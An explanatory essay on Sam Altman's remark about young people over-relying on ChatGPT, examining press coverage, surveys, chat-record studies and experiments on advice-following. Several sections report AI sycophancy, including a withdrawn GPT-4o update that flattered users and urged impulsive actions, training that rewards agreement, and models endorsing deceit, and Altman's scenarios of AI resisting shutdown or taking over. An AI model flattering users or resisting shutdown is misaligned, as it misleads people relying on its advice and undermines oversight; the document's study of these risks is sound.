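# Sam Altman's worry about young people who can't decide anything without ChatGPT

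## What Altman said at the Federal Reserve, and how it was reported

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 22 July 2025 he told a banking conference at the Federal Reserve that some young people say they cannot make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything that is going on in their lives. He called this emotional over-reliance, and said that it felt bad to him and would still feel bad if ChatGPT gave excellent advice.

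Part of the background is ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI introduced it in February 2024 in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). At first, ChatGPT kept particular facts that a user had asked it to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. From 10 April 2025 it could draw on all of a paying user's past chats, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, said made "a huge difference" to how the product works. Free users got a lighter version in June. Altman announced the April change in a post included in Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*, and looked forward to "ai systems that get to know you over your life".

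On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways meant to please them. The post, published on 2 May, lists "emotional over-reliance" among the safety concerns, so OpenAI was already using the phrase before Altman used it in July. OpenAI also admitted in the post that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that this had not been a primary focus, a passage that also appears in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

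### The same habit, described without alarm

Altman had talked about young people's decisions about two months before the Federal Reserve conference. In May 2025 he took questions at AI Ascent, an AI industry event run by Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm with a stake in OpenAI. In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), an audience member asked him for "cool use cases" among the young that might surprise the room. Altman answered that young people use ChatGPT like an operating system, connecting it to their files and keeping complicated prompts in their heads or in a document for pasting. He called this "cool and impressive".

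Altman then said that young people "don't really make life decisions" without asking ChatGPT what they should do. He said it had the full context on every person in their lives, and that "the memory thing has been a real change there". The question had invited him to list attractive uses, and he offered this as one, but he neither praised the habit nor called it a problem. He then sorted users by age, warning that this was a "gross oversimplification". He said older people use ChatGPT in place of Google, people in their twenties and thirties use it as a life adviser, and college students use it as an operating system. By that division, the typical person seeking life advice is an adult and could be 35.

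Later in the session Altman described his ideal form of personalisation, which means giving a chatbot information about the user so that its advice fits that person. He imagined a small model that could take in a person's whole life at once, including every conversation, book and email. In July he would quote young people who obey ChatGPT because it knows them, though in May he had hoped to build something that would know them far better.

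### Three dangers and a chess story

The July audience had come to discuss capital rules for large banks, which set how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, interviewed Altman, mostly about productivity, jobs and fraud. Altman's remarks on young people come near the end of the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), during audience questions. Rob Blackwell of IntraFi, a company that provides deposit services to banks, said everyone had learned from decades of science fiction that AI would kill them. He asked what kept Altman up at night and how to prevent it.

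Altman named three "scary categories". One was misuse, in which an adversary of the United States gets superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before others have a version strong enough to defend themselves, and uses it to design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or rob the financial system. Another was loss of control, in which an AI system resists being switched off. He said this concerned him less than misuse but would be very grave if it happened. He found the third harder to imagine but still "quite scary". In it, the models "kind of accidentally take over the world". They become so much a part of society, and so much smarter than people, that people have to rely on them without understanding what they do, and society drifts somewhere strange "without a drop of malevolence from anyone".

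Altman had raised this concern before. Nagpaul (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘very subtle societal misalignments’ with AI*, reported that Altman told a summit in Dubai he worried about things going "horribly wrong" through "no particular ill intention". He has since raised a related worry under the name "cognitive atrophy", according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman’s underrated AI fear*. In July 2025 he added an example from ordinary life.

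Altman led up to it with a story about chess. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, Altman's father told him that nobody would play chess again. For a while, a human and a computer together played better than either alone. The computer might offer ten moves, and the human would pick the best. People found this comforting, but Altman said it lasted only two or three months before the computers became so good that the human "only made it worse", because the human no longer understood what was going on. Two or three months is far too short, since teams of humans and computers were still winning open tournaments in 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory. But Altman's argument depends only on the order of events, which he has right.

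Altman used young users as his short-term example. He described them as saying, "I can't make any decision in my life without telling ChatGPT everything", and "I'm going to do whatever it says." He said that this felt "really bad" to him, that it was "a really common thing with young people", and that OpenAI was studying it and trying to understand what to do. His long-term example was a US president who cannot do better than follow the recommendation of a future "ChatGPT-7" but cannot really understand it. He imagined himself in the same position, handing the running of OpenAI to the system and wishing it luck.

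Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system comes to give better advice than a person could reach alone.
2. It becomes so much better that the person cannot follow its reasons, and any change the person makes to its advice spoils it. This is the lesson of the chess story.
3. Following the advice is then sensible each time. Altman granted that handing over "might be the right decision in any individual case".
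4. As more people do this in more cases, a large share of society's decisions moves to the system.
5. Nobody fully understands that system, and it goes on changing as it learns from the people who follow it.

Relying on ChatGPT for every decision can therefore be bad even if each piece of advice is right, and Altman said the habit would trouble him even if ChatGPT gave "way better advice than any human therapist". He was less clear about why, speaking of a feeling and of society veering off. One possible reason is that if millions of people take their decisions to one adviser, they all make its mistakes together, and few people are left who have decided otherwise and could notice. OpenAI's post on sycophancy touches on this when it mentions "so many people depending on a single system for guidance". Another possible reason is that running one's own life has a value apart from how well it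 goes. On that view, a single person who obeys ChatGPT has already lost something, whatever happens to society as a whole. Altman's remarks contain a little of both reasons, and he did not choose between them.

The two illustrations also differ more than he acknowledged. The president follows advice that is better than any alternative and beyond human understanding, while advice about a quarrel with a flatmate is usually neither. The user can read the reasons and disagree with them, and Altman supposed that the advice might be good but offered no evidence that it was. So the chess story describes the young people poorly, though it fits the president well. If they do whatever ChatGPT says, the cause is more likely trust, convenience or anxiety than a gap in intelligence, and the word "emotional" in Altman's own label suggests that he thought so too.

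His quotation also combines two kinds of behaviour: telling ChatGPT everything before a decision, and doing whatever it says. At Sequoia he had described only the first. In July he added the second, without saying what he had learned in between. He named no users and gave no figure. The first-person sentences are his rendering of what "young people" say, and no particular person is on record as having said them. His only outright factual claim about the habit was that it is "really common", which could mean a tenth of young users or most of them. He reported no harm from it, and usage figures could not settle his objection to following even good advice.

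### The calculator and Google

Altman had raised the main objection to all this himself earlier in the same conversation. Bowman, who has two teenagers, asked him about children who use ChatGPT to get through their schoolwork. He replied that, according to his grandmother, mathematics teachers called the calculator a disaster and the end of mathematics education when it came out. Schools then began to teach calculus, he said. When Google appeared, Altman was in junior high school, and teachers panicked because nobody would need to memorise the year of a war. His school briefly tried to ban Google and collect pledges not to use it. Then, he said, people realised that they could give students better tools and expect more of them.

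He thought ChatGPT was repeating the pattern. School districts rushed to ban it in December 2022, and by the middle of January some principals and superintendents were calling the bans a huge mistake and ChatGPT the best learning tool ever. He called it "a calculator for words". By this reasoning, a young person who takes every decision to ChatGPT is like a pupil using a calculator. Adults are alarmed, but the habit spreads anyway, and people spend the effort they save on something harder.

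The reply is that people gave those earlier tools narrower tasks. A pupil with a calculator still has to know which sum to do and can check the answer with a rough estimate. Google finds a page, and the reader decides whether to believe it and what to do about it. Someone who describes a failing relationship to ChatGPT and then does what it says has let it make the choice, and misses much of the practice that would teach them to tell good advice from bad. In Altman's stories, people used the effort they saved on arithmetic to do calculus, but it is hard to say what more advanced task they would move on to if ChatGPT decided how they should live.

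This reply is strong if young people do whatever ChatGPT tells them, but weak if they only consult it. A person who asks ChatGPT, thinks it over and then decides is doing roughly what people have always done with parents, friends and priests, except that the adviser is the same for everybody. How persuasive the calculator stories remain therefore depends on what young people do with the advice, which is unclear from Altman's anecdote.

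Elsewhere in the Federal Reserve transcript, Altman said that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he still would not trust it with his health unless a human doctor was involved. He asked whether anyone in the room would rather have ChatGPT alone diagnose them, even knowing it was better, and evidently took the answer to be no. So people do not automatically obey whatever gives the best advice. He also said that he would like an AI agent to read his messages, answer some of them and judge when to interrupt him, so delegation itself plainly does not bother him. He seems to distinguish errands from decisions about the direction of a life, although he never stated this distinction.

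### What the newspapers made of it

Several early reports left out the young users. The Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025) deals only with his warning that criminals can clone voices and get past bank security. Axios' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI "fraud crisis" targeting consumer accounts* (2025) led with the same warning, which was the main news for an audience of bankers. It also reported his surprise at how readily big banks had adopted AI and his message to Washington that AI would be good for the country and its economy. Duffy's CNN story, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of an AI ‘fraud crisis’*, also began with fraud but covered all three dangers, describing the last as "giving the technology too much decision-making power". The Guardian's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job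 categories will disappear* (2025) opened with a future in which "presidents follow ChatGPT's recommendations". Altman had offered that example as a warning, but the Guardian presented it as part of the vision he was selling.

Two reports of 23 July included both Altman's concern about young users and the argument around it. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) listed the three categories, put over-reliance "especially among youth" under the right one and mentioned the calculator and Google. Fortune says it used generative AI to help with the first draft of this report. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential* (Gross, 2025), written for the news service States Newsroom, gave the fullest account of his reasoning. However, Gross was wrong to write that growing reliance on the models "concerns him the most", because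 Altman ranked loss of control below misuse and did not say where reliance ranked.

Other outlets that repeated the quotation tended to leave out its context. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says there’s ‘Something about collectively deciding we're going to live* quoted the remarks about young people at length but omitted the three dangers, the chess story and the president. It then asked whether a man who profits from the habit has any right to criticize it. Gamepressure's *People rely too much on ChatGPT* also gave the quotation nearly in full and added that Reddit users had taken it for marketing. Without the argument about society as a whole, the remark reads like a complaint that people spend too much time on their phones, and "even if ChatGPT gives great advice" makes little sense.

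Storyboard18's *Sam Altman sounds alarm over AI dependence among teens* (2025) departed furthest from the transcript. The Indian trade publication quoted Altman as calling the mindset a "widespread pattern", words that do not appear in the transcript. They are close in meaning to his "a really common thing", but they sound like a finding from data, and he cited none. The headline also changed his "young people" to "teens", which may be because the story cites a Common Sense Media survey of teenagers. The difference matters because the young people who use ChatGPT are largely adults. Duffy's story cites an OpenAI report that more than half of the chatbot's American users are between 18 and 34. Storyboard18 also included the age groups from the Sequoia talk without saying that they came from another occasion, and applied "bad and dangerous" to the individual young user rather than to society's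 collective choice. Zee Business' *‘Bad and Dangerous’* also combined the two talks.

Gross summarised Altman's example as young people over-relying on ChatGPT to make "emotional, life-altering decisions for them". In August, Psychiatric Times (2025) put nearly the same words in quotation marks in a list of Altman's warnings, though Altman had said neither "emotional decisions" nor "life-altering".

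In May 2026, news outlets reported the Sequoia remark again. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Gen Z and millennials are using ChatGPT* (Lake, 2026) updated a story that Fortune had first published on 13 May 2025. The new version placed the talk "last May", updated OpenAI's valuation to $852 billion and gave the original publication date near the end. Other outlets then misdated the talk or left its date unclear. *Sam Altman Says Younger Generation Should Use ChatGPT as a Life Advisor* (Akbar, 2026), published a day later by the Indonesian site Liputan6, dated the talk to May 2026. Neither talk supports the "should" in that headline, and the story presented the young people's remarks that Altman relayed at the Federal Reserve as "the confession of one young user". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reveals how GenZ are using ChatGPT* (Shubham, 2026) gave no date for the talk. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Claims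 ChatGPT is Becoming a 'Life Advisor' for Gen Z* kept "last May" but said in its opening that Altman had "recently highlighted" the shift.

JBizNews' *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Is Using ChatGPT as a ‘Life Advisor’* also cites the $852 billion valuation. It dates the talk to "last month" and says Altman described "a growing number of young people", though he had said nothing about growth. All of these stories went back to one answer he gave in the spring of 2025, but readers who saw them in 2026 could easily have taken them for a second year of evidence.

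## How common the behaviour is: surveys and chat records

Whether Altman was right to call the habit "really common" depends on which behaviour he meant: using a chatbot, asking it for personal advice, acting on that advice without consulting anyone else, or feeling unable to decide without it. The young people he quoted said they could not decide without ChatGPT, but most published figures cover use and advice.

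### Using a chatbot

Chatbot use is common in the UK. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, puts use among adults at about two-thirds. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) covered the survey under a Bangla headline meaning that teenagers now rely on AI chatbots to make decisions. According to the story, just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot, which could include asking it to act like a person and make decisions. Role-play of this kind is very different from letting a chatbot make a real decision, such as which university to attend.

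Readers can easily make the same mistake with a figure from the summer of Altman's remark. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The survey, for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, covered 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It defined companions as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal, such as those on Character.AI. Using ChatGPT in that way counted, but using it for homework help did not. Robb told Education Week (2025) that the percentage was so high he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

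Robb and Mann's figure of 72% includes teenagers who had tried an AI companion only once. Thirteen per cent of teenagers used one daily. Among users, 30% gave entertainment as a reason and 18% gave advice. A third of users had at some point taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person, but only 4% did so frequently. Half of all the teenagers trusted a companion's information or advice little or not at all, 27% trusted it somewhat, and 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely. The figures do not cover whether anyone followed the advice, but the low trust makes it unlikely that teenagers generally did whatever a companion advised.

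### Asking for personal advice

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Twelve per cent said they had used a chatbot to "get emotional support or advice".

The figure is higher for young adults. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. Twenty per cent of those under 30 said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 4% of those aged 50 to 64. This is the best recent survey of young adults, since it is large and Pew has no commercial interest in the results. It supports Altman's view that the habit is more common among the young, though the gap with people in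 their thirties and forties is fairly small.

Broader questions produce much bigger numbers. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Growth over the intervening year may explain some of the gap between that figure and Pew's 12%, but most of it probably comes from the wording. One 15-year-old told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would count towards JED's figure, but he might well not think he gets emotional support from a chatbot, and he wasn't asking it to decide anything.

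One survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), did ask about decisions. The polling firm SSRS conducted it from 18 to 26 March 2026 with 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 49% had used it for advice on "decisions about your future or goals", rising to 64% at ages 16 and 17. Few children of any age asked for such advice constantly. Only 5% of AI users did so daily and another 10% weekly, while 19% did so less than once a month.

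Altman says these young people also tell ChatGPT "everything". YouGov polled 1,126 American adult citizens online between 26 and 29 June 2026. It found that 23% of those under 30 had confided a problem or secret to a chatbot that they had told nobody else, though confiding one secret is much less than telling it everything.

### Acting on the answer

The figure closest to "I'm going to do whatever it says" comes from Uswitch, a British price-comparison firm. The pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults online for Uswitch between 17 and 21 July 2026. Uswitch said in its press release that 18% of adults, and 40% of those aged 18 to 29, had made a personal decision based only on what a chatbot told them.

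Opinium asked a milder question, whether people had ever acted on personal advice from a chatbot "without checking it with anyone else first". Someone who doubted half the advice, looked up the rest and then changed their diet would truthfully answer yes, as would someone who did this once, two years ago. People who do whatever ChatGPT tells them would also answer yes, so 40% is closer to an upper limit on their share than an estimate of it. A representative sample of 2,000 adults contains perhaps 350 people under 30, so chance alone could move the figure by about five points either way.

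In Uswitch's poll, 40% of young Britons had acted on a chatbot's personal advice, while Pew found that 20% of young Americans go to one for emotional support or advice. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Uswitch counted advice on health, money, careers and holidays as personal. Pew asked about some of these separately, and 27% of Americans under 30 used chatbots for medical advice.

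Uswitch also stressed that 48% of those who had asked a chatbot for advice trusted it at least as much as a friend or relative on a personal issue. Most of that 48% trusted the two about equally. Of everyone who had asked for advice, only 20% trusted the chatbot more, and 45% trusted it less.

In its 2026 survey of children, a younger group, Common Sense Media asked whom they would turn to first for advice on decisions about their future. Seventy-five per cent chose a trusted adult, 14% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. A child who asks her mother first may still ask ChatGPT second and prefer its answer. Still, the 5% suggests that chatbots have mostly added to children's existing advisers rather than replaced them.

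### Feeling unable to decide

Altman's claim is mainly about young people being unable to decide things without ChatGPT, which the surveys hardly measure. Common Sense Media came closest, asking children who use AI three questions meant to detect dependency. Twenty per cent said it would be very or somewhat hard to go without AI for a month, as did 42% of daily users. Of those who used AI for homework, 16% had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI. Eleven per cent agreed that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do. Altogether, 29% gave at least one of these answers.

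None of the three questions is about making decisions, and plenty of people would find it hard to go a month without a phone or a car. When asked about the opposite behaviour, 77% of AI users in the survey agreed that they usually try to solve a question themselves before using AI. Daily users were somewhat less independent, but 65% of them still agreed.

### What the chat records contain

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but chatbot companies can look at what users type. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, a team of OpenAI staff and outside economists, used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Questions about health or work fall into other categories, so the true share for personal advice in Uswitch's broad sense must be higher. Among adults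 who had given their age, people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages, but this doesn't show how many of the personal messages came from them.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The signs appeared in only 0.03% of messages, presumably because even attached users write mostly about other things. Attachment is not quite what Altman described, since people who are fond of a chatbot may still make their own decisions, and someone can consult it about everything without feeling attached.

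The most detailed study concerns a different chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic illustrated the three with a person wondering whether to quit a job. Claude might distort their beliefs by giving them false ideas about their suitability for other work. It might distort their values by leading them to put pay and titles above the creative fulfilment they actually care about. It might distort their actions by writing a cover letter that leaves out their real motives and that they send unchanged.

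A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining transcript from "none" to "severe" on all three kinds of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependency on it, and the user's vulnerability. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and a model summarised each group, so that researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

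| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion of beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Distortion of values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Distortion of actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
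| Dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 | The user cannot get through the day without the AI |

A young person who did whatever ChatGPT said would belong under severe distortion of actions, the rarest of these ratings at 1 in 6,000 conversations. Moderate distortion of actions, at 1 in 113, covers users who regularly hand over some significant decisions and keep asking what they should do. If Altman's quotation is an exaggeration and he is describing these users, the habit is about fifty times as common. The severe figures are also less certain than they look. Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If Opus rated even a small share of moderate conversations as severe, or the reverse, the 1 in 6,000 figure would change a lot.

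The rates also differ widely by subject. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about their love life is therefore in a higher-risk group than average.

Sharma and colleagues found a group of users in the conversations with severe dependency who closely resemble Altman's description. They consulted Claude compulsively about medicine, law, parenting, work and relationships, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges. The summary includes the phrase "I can not make a decision and just cry", and another user asks whether to shower or eat first. A model chose these phrases as illustrations, and they aren't verbatim quotations, but they are better evidence that such people exist than a remark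 at a conference.

Claude seldom pushed the users who repeatedly asked it what to do. They asked for verdicts and scripts, with questions such as "what should I do" and "am I wrong", usually accepted the answer, and often came back for instructions on the next step. Anthropic described them as voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude obliged. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations. That figure is probably too low, since people who regret a message may not return to tell Claude.

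In a separate set of chats that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than the average chat. Approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgments. It stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they had not noticed the beliefs were false. People who rate chats are not typical users, and Anthropic expects them to over-represent very good and very bad experiences. The share of rated chats with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic could not tell whether behaviour had changed or only the kind of person who leaves ratings.

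### From a small rate to a large number

Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 1 in 2,500, severe dependency would appear in 40,000 of them, which is reason enough for a company to work on the problem even though it is very rare.

The 40,000 are conversations, not people. If each dependent user had ten such conversations a day, there would be only 4,000 dependent users. The count can also understate the problem, because a dependent user may have many ordinary chats that show no sign of it. If 1% of users were dependent, everyone chatted equally often, and dependent users showed it in one of every 25 chats, the rate would still be 1 in 2,500 conversations. The rate also can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT, whose users may want different things from it and get different answers.

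Much of the apparent conflict between surveys and records comes from what they count. A survey counts anyone who has done something even once. Records count each conversation or message, so one request for advice about a break-up is a tiny share of the total if the same person has asked for help with essays and code hundreds of times. The thresholds also differ. Uswitch counted anyone who had acted on advice without asking another person, while a severe rating in the Claude records required someone to hand over decisions across much of their life. It is quite possible that 40% of young adults have done the first and well under 1% do the second.

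The records also cannot show whether the problem is specific to young people. Sharma and colleagues rated single transcripts and did not break down their results by age, so the person asking whether to shower or eat first could be 19 or 60. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted, so the data should not include any. OpenAI is in the best position to test Altman's claim properly, which would require counting dependent ChatGPT users rather than conversations and comparing age groups.

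## What experiments show about chatbot advice and flattery

Experiments are needed to find out how chatbots affect people, because surveys and chat records only describe how people use them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on personal advice that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran with 2,302 British adults in July 2025. It was already under way when Altman spoke at the Federal Reserve.

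Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions on the subject and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o. The researchers assigned people at random to nine conditions. In eight, GPT-4o discussed the participant's own problem, and its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete suggestions or included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, a control, participants talked about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and said whether they had followed the advice.

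### Following the advice

Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about a hobby. The hobby figure suggests that a good part of the 75.6% has nothing to do with personal problems. Trying a new board game is easy, and some people will say they followed advice whatever it was. GPT-4o also gave more advice in the personal conversations, so those participants had more chances to follow some of it. The trial had no human advisers, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed a friend's advice just as readily.

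The young people in Altman's quotation gave "It knows me" as a reason for obeying ChatGPT, and the trial slightly supports them. When GPT-4o had a participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. That is about one extra person in 24, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for a chatbot that stores hundreds of conversations. But nearly three-quarters of people followed the advice when the chatbot had only what they had typed in 20 minutes, so the extra personal information can't be the main reason they listened.

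Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of chatbot memory over a longer period. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which could draw on earlier chats with some of them. Those participants rated its memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among the others. They did not find it more engaging, likeable or helpful, though they did see it as slightly more of a friend. The researchers also varied how hard the model tried to befriend people. Even without memory, participants rated the friendlier versions 13 points higher for personalisation. A young person who feels that ChatGPT knows them may therefore be responding partly to its manner.

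Participants in the UK trial were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. An AI model rated the main advice in each conversation by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was, and over 60% of people followed even the advice it rated as high-stakes. But few conversations reached the top of that scale, and most participants brought fairly ordinary problems. The trial shows that people will act on a chatbot's suggestion about a job or a relationship, but it is weak evidence about decisions such as whether to divorce.

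Younger participants were somewhat more likely to follow the advice, as were religious believers and experienced chatbot users. The age effect was small, and it may arise because younger people trust chatbots more or because they bring problems that are easier to act on. Nobody in the trial was under 18.

Following the advice did not clearly help. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had talked about a hobby, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. The researchers also found no signs of harm, as about 6% to 8% of every group got worse on short tests of depression or anxiety. Both groups had used a chatbot, so the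 trial doesn't show how either would have fared without one.

The advice seems to have been reasonably safe. A filter trained on professionals' ratings checked every reply, and a later review found that only 0.09% were potentially harmful. Most people followed the advice, but it did them no more good than a chat about hobbies, so it fell far short of the adviser Altman describes, who outperforms any human therapist.

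The trial has other limits. It relied on participants' own reports of what they did after a single conversation that the researchers arranged. The filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them, which an ordinary chatbot might not do, and participants were told to treat the advice with caution. Most importantly for Altman's claim, the researchers did not measure dependence, and someone who takes a chatbot's suggestion about sleep may still be able to decide things alone.

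### How user approval produces flattery

People's readiness to follow a chatbot's advice is more worrying if it tells them what they want to hear, and common training methods can make this more likely. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the scores come from human preferences, so if people prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score higher and the model learns to agree more often.

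In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that, by its own account, had made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

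OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI had treated user approval as a sign that the model was fine, although user approval had helped cause the problem. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025).

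Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human feedback makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees with it 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and β = 2 raises it to about 65%. If corrections score higher, the same training makes agreement rarer. Agreement becomes more common when the average of e^(βr), where r is an answer's score, is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. Because the exponential gives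 extra weight to very high scores, a few agreeing answers that people love can make agreement more common even if the typical correction scores better.

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often publicly available scoring models give agreement a higher score than correction. They took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so training on approval doesn't always lead to flattery. But these questions had right answers. It is harder for a rater to notice that an agreeable reply is a bad one when there is no right answer, as is often the case in a quarrel with a partner.

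They also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works this way, and in the Claude records, users gave above-average ratings to chats with a potential for distortion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines sycophancy at different stages of training, disputes that human preferences are the cause.

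### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford (2025) measured how much chatbots flatter people who ask for personal advice, and how the flattery affects them. Their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported the first results, and *Science* published an expanded version in March 2026. The researchers tested 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some questions were ordinary requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum's users had decided that they had.

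Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that models endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did on two sets of questions. They also endorsed harmful behaviour, including deceit and illegal conduct, 47% of the time. When one user said he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

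The figures are less damning than they seem. The forum had condemned everyone in the Reddit set, so any lenient verdict counted as sycophancy. In the preprint, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, about the rate expected from random guessing. The 47% for harmful behaviour excluded replies that took no clear side, which were the large majority. By the preprint's figures, only about a tenth of a typical model's replies to such statements were outright endorsements. The ordinary advice questions are better evidence, since people endorsed the asker in 39% of them and the models did so much more often.

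More than 2,400 people took part in the published experiments. Some imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply, while others talked to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other had instructions to treat them as unjustified. The preprint gives these effects for its 1,604 participants:

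| Ratings after sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

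The effects on judgment were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic case. In that case, a 25% rise was about one point on a seven-point scale. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became surer they were right may well have been right. People rated both chatbots as equally objective, which suggests they did not notice the flattery.

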